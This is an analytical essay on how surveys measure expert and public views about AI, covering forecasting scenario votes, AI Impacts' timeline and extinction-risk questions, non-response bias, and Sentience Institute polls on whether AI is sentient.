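The institute asked about votes because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could objectively mark a direct prediction right or wrong. The panel's vote will be a definite number, and the institute can reward those who predicted it well. In the 2022 tournament, it similarly paid bonuses to participants who accurately predicted one another's forecasts. One of the report's authors defended treating the results as probabilities on these grounds, but conceded that the report should have mentioned the words "best matching" and explained the method.

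By 2 December 2025 the institute had gone further and corrected both the report and its public summary, which now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording matches the question, but readers cannot tell from it how many respondents answered a different one. The 23% may be partly a forecast of votes and partly the probability that the institute originally reported.

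Bouchard had originally objected to the scenarios, arguing that calling one of them "slow" could anchor respondents by making a good deal of progress look like the least they should expect. In that scenario, AI can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, write literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, and make songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Household robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. Panelists could not choose anything slower.

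The report's author replied that "best matching" covers worlds with less progress than the slow scenario, and that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand this. Adding scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and some people had complained that AI could already do everything in the slow one. AI's progress in software and research since then has weakened the claim that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, but a panelist who expected stagnation still had no accurate option.

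Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, found the results reassuring. He argued that if respondents had regarded the slow scenario as wildly ambitious, they would surely have given it more than 28%. Bouchard answered that a very high figure for the slow scenario could equally have been taken as evidence that the framing had not influenced respondents. If any result can count as a sign that the framing did no harm, results from a single version cannot settle the matter. To test the framing, the institute would have to give some panelists a set of scenarios that starts with almost no progress.

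## The large surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, the research project that Katja Grace leads, routinely gives random groups of respondents different versions of its questions. Its Expert Survey on Progress in AI is the source of the claim that AI researchers put the chance of extinction at 5%. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest results, from 2024. According to the rest of the title, those researchers see advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so the dates they expect have probably moved closer again.

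The 5% became famous through the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, compared with 738 in 2022 and 352 in 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) invited people who had published in the previous year at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The 2022 survey had drawn on only two of those conferences. In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers, offered each $50, and sent many reminders. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In the journal version of the paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 15% of those contacted took part, down from 17% in 2022.

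To keep the survey to about 15 minutes, AI Impacts put most questions to a random 5% to 50% of the respondents. In total, 2,637 people, or 95% of the sample, answered one of three similar questions, and 655 of them answered the one about extinction within 100 years. Some critics saw only the figure of 655 and wrongly concluded that the rest of the sample had skipped the question.

### Every task or every occupation

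AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to outperform people at everything, and describes this milestone in two ways. It asks some researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and others when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply. It tells both groups to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

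| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two dates should be nearly the same. An occupation is either a bundle of tasks or one large, complicated task, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. If anything, the date for occupations should be earlier, because some tasks are not part of anybody's job. Instead, it was 69 years later in the 2023 survey, and the gap was even wider in the 2022 survey.

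Grace and colleagues call this a framing effect only "insofar as" the two descriptions refer to the same event, and they give several reasons why respondents may have read them differently. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not "task", or may think about when employers will replace their staff, despite the instruction not to. A job may also seem to involve more than its tasks, since someone has to decide which task to do next and take the blame if it goes wrong.

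The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap. The researchers gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so their figure for 2037 was probably around 30%. They gave only a 10% chance that machines could carry out every occupation by 2037. If a disruption to science were the only reason for the difference, they would have to think the chance of avoiding one until 2037 was only about one in three (10% divided by 30%), and few AI researchers can have been that pessimistic.

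The preceding questions are a more likely explanation. Before estimating when machines could do every occupation, respondents estimated when they could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common category, with 91 answers, was computer and mathematical jobs, which includes their own. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs than someone asked about tasks, who may never think of a hard case. If so, the later date might be the more considered one. AI Impacts could test this by leaving out the questions about individual jobs for a random half of the respondents.

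Another result in the survey supports the earlier date. Researchers estimated how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Grace and colleagues projected that rate of progress forward, and the median projection reached human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years that researchers gave for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. But a projection for one area of AI is weak evidence about the hardest jobs in the economy, and people may be poor judges of how far their field still has to go.

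### Asking for a year or for a chance

The dates also depend on whether AI Impacts asks for years or for probabilities. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do every task. The other half estimated the chance that this would happen within given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Anyone with a settled view would give the same forecast either way, because both formats produce three points on the same probability curve.

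The researchers asked for years expected a 50% chance in 17 years, and those asked for probabilities expected it in 34. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year fall in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023, which attracted far more attention. People asked for the chance within ten years may hesitate to give a high figure for something so dramatic, and the 50-year option may suggest that the question is about the distant future. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in all three surveys up to 2023. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

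The published date is therefore a compromise between two formats, and it also depends on how the answers are combined. Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each researcher's three points, average all the curves, and find the year when the average reaches 50%. If half of the researchers thought there was a 90% chance by 2047 and the other half thought there was a 10% chance, the average would be 50% even though nobody believed it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the date for every task was originally 2059, but it became 2060 after small changes to the code and the data cleaning.

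The change over time is more trustworthy than any one date. In 2022 the combined forecast put AI doing every task 37 years away. A year later, even the format that produces later dates gave 34 years, so a different mix of formats can't explain the fall. Surveying more conferences probably didn't cause it either, since respondents from the original two had very similar opinions to everyone else. Researchers seem to have brought their forecasts forward after the release of ChatGPT, although the dates they moved from and to remain unclear.

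### Three questions about extinction

In 2023, each researcher also answered one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the stated cause and in whether they had a deadline.

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
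| "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

AI could end humanity if people lost control of it, but also in other ways, such as if terrorists used it to design a virus. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general. A researcher who gave 10% to the first and 5% to the second would be making a mistake, much as YouGov's respondents did when more of them worried about nuclear weapons ending humanity than about humanity ending from any cause.

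Each researcher saw only one of the two questions, so none of them made this mistake in the survey, and any single answer could be part of a consistent set of beliefs. But if every researcher were consistent, each would give loss of control no higher a probability than AI in general. The group asked about loss of control should then have had a median no higher than the other group's, apart from chance differences between the two random groups.

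The medians exaggerate the effect of the wording. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump when only a few people answer differently. The median is 5% when 47% of a group answer 10% or more, and 10% when 51% do. A difference of four percentage points was therefore enough to double the median, and chance alone could produce that difference in groups of this size.

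The means are better evidence that the effect is real. They differ by 3.2 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3 points based on the standard deviations that Grace and colleagues report. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10%, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%, though fewer than 170 people answered each question. Some researchers would therefore probably contradict themselves if they saw both questions, but the survey can't show how many. The share who would give 10% or more to loss of control but less than 10% to AI in general could be anywhere from 4% to 51%.

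Mentioning loss of control may have made extinction easier to imagine by suggesting how it could happen. Alternatively, the question's grammar may have misled some researchers. A hurried reader could take the "probability" of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing human extinction" to mean the chance of extinction once people have already lost control. That chance could reasonably be higher than the chance of extinction from AI in general, so researchers who read the question that way would not be contradicting themselves.

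Adding a 100-year deadline made little difference. It lowered the mean by 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error, and left the median at 5%. The researchers may expect almost all of the danger to come this century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline. Comparing answers for deadlines of 10, 100 and 1,000 years would help distinguish between these explanations.

AI Impacts argues that because all three medians are at least 5%, the typical researcher puts the total risk from AI, at any time and from any cause, at 5% or more. The argument is valid if people's answers are consistent with the rules of probability, and the result for loss of control is some evidence that they aren't always. But the medians of three random groups are unlikely to all be well above what the researchers believed unless something the questions shared, such as the percentage format, inflated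 them all.

### "Extremely bad" outcomes

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question about the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better than people. They had to assume that such machines would exist and divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and this consistency has helped make the figure look like a settled fact about the field.

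Between 2022 and 2023, the median for "extremely bad" stayed the same, but the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Reporting only the median would miss this apparent decline in pessimism. The means on the questions about extinction hardly moved, however, so it is unclear whether researchers' opinions changed or something else caused the drop.

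The answers to the two kinds of question are also hard to reconcile. The means on the extinction questions were between 14% and 19%, but the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was 9%. If extinction and severe disempowerment are extremely bad, and only machines this capable could cause them, respondents should not have rated them more likely than all extremely bad outcomes together. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the 9% figure, since raising one meant lowering another. Some researchers may also think that people could permanently lose power and still live well, and so count disempowerment as neutral or even good.

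The same people answered the question about extinction or disempowerment and the question about extremely bad outcomes, whereas different groups answered the three extinction questions. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so other researchers could count how many people gave extinction or disempowerment a higher probability than extremely bad outcomes of every kind. That would measure individuals' inconsistency directly instead of inferring it from the difference between groups.

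### How the answers became a 5% chance of extinction

According to *Scientific American*, many headlines in January 2024 said that researchers think there is a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The researchers had given 5% to extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the headlines left out the second half. AI Impacts says it added those words because it was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, even if some people survived. Grace concedes that it is unclear how much of the 5% represents literal extinction. There is some evidence that the fraction is low, since some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments and, in Grace's experience, AI researchers more often express concern about other things.

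Besides widening the range of outcomes that count, the word "disempowerment" may also bring different causes to mind. A person asked about extinction may think of an engineered virus, while a person asked about permanent disempowerment may think of machines owning the factories and running the governments. Asking a random half of respondents about extinction alone would show how much of the 5% remains, which nobody can currently work out from the published answers.

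Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* combined two of the questions and omitted disempowerment. It reported a 5% chance that AI "will become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but the median answer to the question about loss of control was 10%. IFLScience called the 5% the "mean prediction", although the means for the same questions were 16.2% and 14.4%.

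Writers who want a higher figure can quote the mean. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, says that researchers estimate a 14.4% risk of extinction within 100 years, which is about three times the median of 5% for the same question. The mean is higher because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. The median would be 5% no matter how far above 5% those answers were.

Both figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. The median describes a researcher in the middle of the field. The mean is closer to what a government would want if it had to act on a single probability and gave every researcher's estimate equal weight. It is also more affected by people who answer 50% because they have no idea. If a tenth of respondents did that, they would contribute 5 points to a mean of 16.2%, almost a third of it.

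"Researchers think there's a 5% chance" also suggests more agreement than there was. On the general question about AI advances, the median was 5% and the middle half of the answers spanned 19 points, so they must have run from below 5% to about 20% or slightly more. It would be just as accurate to say that a quarter of researchers put the chance at roughly 20% or higher, or that about half put it at 5% or lower.

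Answers to other questions suggest that most respondents were not alarmed. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from highly advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% of those asked thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Still, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. These answers are compatible with a 5% chance of disaster, since someone who expects a good outcome can still want more work on preventing a disaster.

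### Critics of the questions

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, several researchers objected to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that asking people to assume machines will outperform humans at every task could turn almost any answer into support for an alarming conclusion.

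That is true of the question about five outcomes, because a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible still has to say how they would turn out. But the three extinction questions don't make this assumption. They refer only to future AI advances or systems, so a researcher who expects nothing dangerous from them can answer zero. Their medians were still 5% or 10%, so the assumption can't explain the headline figure.

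Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, complaining that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The objection is fair, because two people who both answer 5% may be imagining entirely different scenarios. But specifying a mechanism would not necessarily lower the estimates. The question about loss of control came closest to specifying one, and it received the highest estimates of the three questions.

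Others questioned the survey's funding. AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a philosophical movement that regards AI as one of the main threats to humanity's survival. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely. People who worry about extinction may still think of more questions about it, but AI Impacts publishes the questions, so readers can judge this. Half the respondents in 2023 first answered questions about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality.

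Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and thought the money would be better spent on such an analysis. Grace doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and sees their main value as disproving the once common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about it. Showing that some AI researchers are worried requires a much less precise survey than supporting the 5% figure does.

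### The researchers who did not answer

In 2023, 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted did not take part. If those who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the results will have non-response bias, even if the questions were perfect. Grace has replied to this objection at length, more convincingly on some points than on others.

Dropouts could hardly have affected the 2023 results, because 95% of the people who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts calculates that the median would still have been 5% even if it was unconcerned people who left or skipped the extinction question. But in 2022, only 73% of respondents finished, and the mean for "extremely bad" outcomes was higher than in 2023. Unconcerned people leaving early could explain that difference. So could a real change of opinion, and the medians were identical in both years, so dropouts probably had little effect.

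People could also leave before answering anything, and about 15% of those who look at the questions do, according to Grace. They can see only the first three pages without answering, and only the third mentions extinction. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a chance of at least 5%. If everyone who left did so because they thought the danger negligible, counting them would lower that share to 49% and the median to just below 5%. Even this worst case, which is very unlikely, would not change the picture much.

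The large majority of non-respondents never opened the survey. Grace's best argument about them is that most of them could not have known it would mention extinction. When AI Impacts varied the logos and affiliations on its invitations in 2022, the response rate did not change systematically, so recognising an organisation known for its interest in AI risk was probably not why researchers answered. AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as researchers in general and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall figures.

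Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she doesn't usually reply to strangers who ask her to do more work. She told *Scientific American* that such surveys probably attract people with fewer emails to answer, who are likely to be more junior. Grace and colleagues mostly answered this point by finding that seniority had little effect on estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences. That objection still stands. Adding four general venues in 2023 made no difference to the results, but it could not show what ethics specialists would have said.

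A modest nonresponse bias could move the median. The median among everyone invited would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the non-respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of the respondents. A gap of nine or ten points between people who answer a survey and people who don't is plausible. The median might then be 2% or 3% instead of 5%.

There is some evidence for a figure in that range. In 2019, another team surveyed people who had published at two of the same conferences, using what appears to be the same set of five outcomes. About 20% took part, a higher rate than in AI Impacts' recent surveys, and Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. The median may be accurate only to within a few points, with 5% a popular round number in that region. This is a simpler explanation than opinion dipping between 2016 and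 2022 and then returning to exactly 5%.

It is much safer to claim only that serious concern about the danger extends beyond a handful of eccentrics in the field. In 2023, about 38% of the people who answered the question, or roughly 1,000 published AI researchers, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. Those 1,000 would remain even if every non-respondent would have written zero.

### Researchers who had hardly thought about it

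Grace's strongest reply on non-response draws on a question AI Impacts asked about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10% said a great deal. Among those who said "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample. People who had thought so little about the subject are unlikely to have joined the survey because of it, so committed worriers can't account for the median.

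AI Impacts also explained each answer option with an example. The example for "a lot" was "I have thought enough to have my own views on the topic". People who chose "a little" were two steps below that, and the example for "very little" was not being able to remember thinking about the topic. Taken literally, these researchers had no views of their own on the subject but still gave a probability for the end of humanity, which comes close to the definition of a non-attitude.

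*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a smaller survey of AI experts, is consistent with this. It found that many of them were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. They may be well placed to judge how fast the technology will improve but may not have considered why it might be dangerous.

Grace and colleagues can reply that a judgement can be useful even if the respondent formed it while answering the survey. A structural engineer who has never thought about a particular bridge can still guess better than a passer-by whether it will fall down. Similarly, a researcher who has trained neural networks for ten years knows how often they behave unexpectedly, and may apply this knowledge to the question. If researchers who had thought carefully about the question beforehand and those who hadn't both answer 5%, the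 evidence may support that figure.

But people could also agree because they share a habit of using numbers. The college graduates gave 5% for extinction, and far less when asked for odds, which suggests that people with no firm view readily answer 5%. So the agreement between the two groups of researchers shows that people who care about AI risk did not produce the median, which is what Grace set out to show, but it doesn't show that the typical researcher had an opinion before being asked.

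Converse's method could distinguish between the explanations. AI Impacts could ask the same researchers the same question again some months later and see whether those who had thought little about it gave similar answers both times. It could also use its existing data to check whether the difference between the questions on loss of control and on AI in general comes mainly from this group. If the wording affected this group's estimates but not those of researchers who had thought more about the question, the 5% would look like a non-attitude in this group and an opinion among the rest.

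### Changing who is asked and changing the question

Two other surveys help separate the effect of who was asked from the effect of what they were asked. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, about 50% more than AI Impacts did in 2023. Their respondents were broadly similar to those of AI Impacts, but they asked mainly about attitudes instead of predictions and compared the answers with the public's.

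AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, considers this survey weaker than its own. Its main complaints are a response rate of 4%, little apparent effort to measure non-response bias, and the exclusion of about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. The low response rate matters less than it seems to. The error that non-response adds to an average is

(1 − *r*) × (average of respondents − average of non-respondents)

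where *r* is the response rate. Suppose that respondents put a risk at 9% on average and non-respondents would have put it at 5%. A survey with a 15% response rate would then overstate the average by 3.4 points, and a survey with a 4% response rate would overstate it by 3.8. At response rates this low, nearly everything depends on how different the non-respondents are, so AI Impacts' checks on that difference are worth more than its extra eleven points of response.

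Survey results can also depend on which AI researchers are sampled. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 25% of those working in the AI industry thought companies should be free to train their systems on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics who study AI sided with the public, and were even more likely to want companies to get explicit permission from creators. A survey that reached more people in industry could therefore report a different view among "AI researchers" even if it asked the same question.

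The respondents differed much more in a survey from February 2026. Before a summit on threats to humanity's survival, the organisers asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. They were leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields. Most had presumably chosen their work because they thought such risks were high, so their median is not an estimate of what AI experts in general believe.

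| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI within 100 years | 5% |
| Existential risk experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 4.75% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, March 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, if companies are largely unimpeded | 40–60% |

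The difference between the researchers' 5% and the leaders' 25% may be partly due to the wording of the questions. The leaders' question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. It also left out the words "similarly" and "severe", so it might include a future in which people lose control but live comfortably. One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment would not necessarily be bad. Another wondered how much control most people have over their lives today.

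The existential risk experts in the table, whose median Grace and colleagues cite, took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. They were similar to the safety leaders, but they estimated the risk of literal extinction from AI, and their median was about a fifth of the leaders'. The narrower event may explain much of the difference, but the comparison can't show how much, because there were only 15 of these experts and AI had advanced a great deal by 2026.

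The Harvard audience is the best evidence that survey results depend on who is asked as well as on how the question is worded. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from AI Impacts' survey, and the audience's mean answer before the event was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The changes to the question probably don't explain most of that gap, since the three wordings used in 2023 moved the researchers' mean by only 5 points.

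The wording of a question may affect the dates people give as much as who answers it. The safety leaders gave a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs that existed in 2025. The researchers' date for every occupation was 2116. The leaders expect faster progress, and they answered more than two years later, but they also had an easier milestone, since the last few occupations could delay the automation of all jobs by decades without affecting the date for "more than 90%". Several leaders said that including physical jobs had made their dates later, and one put the effect at one to three years. If that is typical, physical work explains little of the 69-year gap between the researchers' dates for every task and every occupation.

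## The Sentience Institute's polls on whether AI is sentient

The Sentience Institute asks Americans whether any AI that already exists is sentient, rather than asking them to predict a future event such as extinction. About one in six said yes in both 2021 and 2026.

The Sentience Institute is a non-profit that wants people to extend moral concern to every being that can feel. It asks whether AI is sentient as part of a long questionnaire, the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The institute's *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (2026) gives headline results from the fifth wave and the dates and sizes of all five waves.

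| Wave | US adults surveyed |
|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | 1,232 |
| April–June 2023 | 1,169 |
| November–December 2024 | 1,099 |
| November 2025 | 1,151 |
| November 2026 | 1,344 |

AIMS surveyed new people in each wave, so it can track overall public opinion, but it can't show whether the same person gives the same answer twice, which Converse's panel could.

The institute's samples, which it calls nationally representative, come from opt-in panels rather than random selection. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, explain that the polling company Ipsos recruits respondents from its own panel and several others to match the country on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income. The institute then weights the answers on the same six traits. Panel members may still differ from other Americans in ways the census doesn't record.

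AIMS has an advantage over most polls about AI because it defines its terms. Respondents read that sentience is "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering" (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*). By this definition, a chatbot that writes brilliant essays but feels nothing is not sentient. The definition of "robots/AIs" is looser, covering robots, computer programs that solve problems and virtual copies of human brains, whether they exist now or might exist later.

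The order of the questions may bias the answers. Respondents are asked about existing AI after about 50 other items, including whether torturing sentient AIs is wrong and whether sentient AIs should have legal rights. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that the survey "likely implied" that artificial sentience was possible. Answering those earlier questions may make people more willing to believe that an AI can suffer. Asking a random half of the sample about existing AI first would show whether the order affects the answers.

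### Who says yes

*Data Publication for the 2021 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (Pauketat, 2022) reported that 18% of respondents in the first wave thought sentient AI already existed. In 2026 the figure was 17%. With samples of this size, AIMS can't reliably detect a change of less than about 3 points, so the one-point difference isn't evidence that opinion changed.

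Some respondents answered neither yes nor no. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) gives the full breakdown of answers for 2023, and Pauketat and colleagues give it for 2024. In 2024, the institute also gave the survey to 1,510 people on Prolific.

| Is any existing AI sentient? | Yes | No | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS, 2023 | 18.8% | 42.2% | 39.0% |
| AIMS, 2024 | 17% | 45% | 38% |
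| Prolific, 2024 | 11% | 64% | 25% |

A journalist could accurately use the 2024 wave to report either that only one American in six thinks some AI is sentient or that fewer than half of Americans say none is.

The stability of the "yes" share is odd. The first respondents answered a year before ChatGPT came out, when few of them can have had a real conversation with a machine. By the fifth wave, many Americans were having one every day. If people were judging the AI of the day, a change that large should have moved the answers. Perhaps two effects cancelled out, with better chatbots persuading some people that machines can feel while daily use persuaded others that they are only tools. Respondents' ratings of how far current AI experiences emotions and has feelings give this some support, since they rose between 2021 and 2023, then fell back to their 2021 level by 2026. But the "yes" share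 hardly moved even in 2023, so it may have little to do with actual systems.

In a supplementary survey in 2023, the institute asked about ChatGPT by name, and a smaller share called it sentient than said yes to the general question about AI. (The two-thirds of people who saw at least some consciousness in ChatGPT were answering a different question, on a scale of degrees.) Anyone who thinks ChatGPT is sentient must also think that some AI is, but a person can think that some AI is sentient without meaning ChatGPT, so the lower figure is not a framing effect. Some of those who said yes to the general question must have had another system in mind, or no particular system. AIMS has no question about which system respondents mean, so they could have been thinking of a humanoid robot, a voice assistant, or a system they believed the military was keeping secret.

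Some respondents may also have taken "sentient" to mean intelligent. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, covered the latest wave for the technology site 404 Media and explained "artificial general intelligence" as "sentient machines". The term usually means AI as capable as a person across most intellectual work. If a journalist writing about the survey can equate the two, some respondents probably did too, even with a definition in front of them.

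Other answers from 2021 suggest that many people's views were not firm. When the institute asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 35% said yes, 24% said no and 42% weren't sure. But when it asked how likely AI was to become sentient within 100 years, the average answer was 60%. If everyone who said "yes" had answered 100% and everyone who said "no" had answered 0%, the people who weren't sure would have had to average 61%. Either the undecided leaned towards expecting sentient AI once they had to choose a number, or some people gave a positive probability to something they had just called impossible. Pauketat and colleagues cite these answers as a sign that framing matters.

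### Why the Prolific sample said yes less often

The 6-point gap between the two samples in 2024 is much larger than any change in the "yes" share over five years. Experience with AI might explain the gap. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI, compared with 29% in the main sample, and people who use chatbots may be less easily impressed by them. Although Prolific users were less likely to think AI was already sentient, more of them thought sentient AI was possible (41%, compared with 35%).

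But the institute's analysis counts against this explanation. People with more exposure to AI tended to attribute more mind to it, yet Prolific users had more exposure than the main sample and gave lower ratings. Differences in age, sex, income and politics did not account for the gap either.

Pauketat and colleagues conclude that Prolific can't stand in for a nationally representative sample. This is fair with regard to background, since the Prolific sample was more educated and more liberal than the country. However, the differences in answers suggest that the main Ipsos sample may also have a problem. Prolific users scored lower on concern for how people treat sentient AI, on caution about developing it, and on how much mind and threat they saw in AI. Caring less about AI's welfare wouldn't explain why they also saw less threat. Their scores could be lower on all of these because fewer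 of them agree with everything, or because they were less interested in the subject. The pattern therefore doesn't prove that the Ipsos respondents were careless, but matching the census on six traits doesn't rule that out.

### How mistaken answers add up

Errors matter more for a figure like 17% than for one near 50%. Call the false-yes rate the share of people who don't believe that any AI is sentient but tick "yes" anyway, and the false-no rate the share of believers who tick something else. Then

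observed share = true share × (1 − false-no rate) + (1 − true share) × false-yes rate

If 100 of 1,000 respondents think that some AI is sentient, and 10% of people on each side tick the wrong answer by mistake, then 90 of those 100 tick "yes" and so do 90 of the other 900. The poll reports 18%, and half of the people who ticked "yes" don't hold the view. The errors don't cancel out because nine times as many people can give a false "yes" as a false "no". If opinion had been evenly divided, the same error rates would have left the result at 50%.

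The formula also works backwards, to find the true share that would produce the 17% in the 2026 survey.

| Error rate in each direction | True share behind an observed 17% |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 15% | 3% |

At an error rate of 17%, the poll would get its result even if nobody in the country believed that any AI was sentient.

Some respondents give false answers because they are joking or careless. In 2020, Pew Research Center estimated that 4% to 7% of respondents in opt-in polls gave bogus answers, compared with about 1% in panels recruited from random addresses. Many of the bogus respondents gave positive answers whatever the question, which inflates the share of "yes" answers. In a later Pew experiment, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. AIMS includes an attention check, but most of Pew's bogus respondents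 had passed one too.

Bogus respondents can't account for all of the 17% who said yes. Suppose that 7% of the AIMS sample were bogus and all of them said yes. The other 10 points would still come from genuine respondents, about 11% of whom would have said yes. If the bogus respondents chose among the three answers at random, they would add only about 2 points. For the share who really believe AI is sentient to be 3% or less, many sincere people would also have to say yes by mistake, for example because they took "sentient" to mean "clever" or were guessing. Most of the guessers should have chosen "not sure", and more than a third of the sample did choose it.

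Errors could also make the figure too low. Someone who suspects that a chatbot has feelings may be embarrassed to say so, even in an online form. If three in ten believers hid their belief and everyone else answered accurately, the true share would be 24%.

Nobody knows the error rates, but researchers could narrow them down using the existing data, which the Sentience Institute offers for download on its *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* page. They could count how many people said that some AI is sentient after rating AI's capacity for emotions and feelings at zero out of 100 a few screens earlier. They could also look for people who said that AI was already sentient and then estimated that sentient AI was another 20 years away. Such people had either misunderstood the definition or weren't paying attention.

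### Banning sentient AI and respecting it

AIMS also includes agree-disagree items about sentient AI, most of them on how people should treat it. Gault gives the 2026 results for the last two statements in the table.

| Statement | Agreed in 2021 | Agreed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| I support a global ban on developing sentience in AI | 58% | 69% |
| Sentient AIs deserve respect | 75% | 64% |
| I support welfare standards for sentient AIs | 59% | 51% |
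| Sentient AIs belong in the moral circle | 48% | 37% |
| I support legal rights for sentient AIs | 37% | 31% |

The institute calculates these percentages after leaving out everyone who chose "no opinion", and it counts people who "somewhat agree" as agreeing. In 2021, 17% had no opinion on the ban, so the 58% reported as supporting it made up only 48% of the whole sample. The institute hasn't hidden this, but readers wouldn't know it from the press release. If people chose "no opinion" about as often in 2026, the 69% for a ban would be about 57% of all respondents, and the 51% for welfare standards would be about 42%.

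A person can consistently want a ban on sentient AI and also want people to respect it. At least a third of those with opinions must have agreed with both statements, since 69% and 64% add up to 133%. Similarly, many people would ban human cloning but still insist that a cloned child had the same rights as any other. Someone might even want a ban for the AI's own sake. The institute based the ban question partly on a proposal by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who wants a moratorium on artificial consciousness because it might create new forms of suffering.

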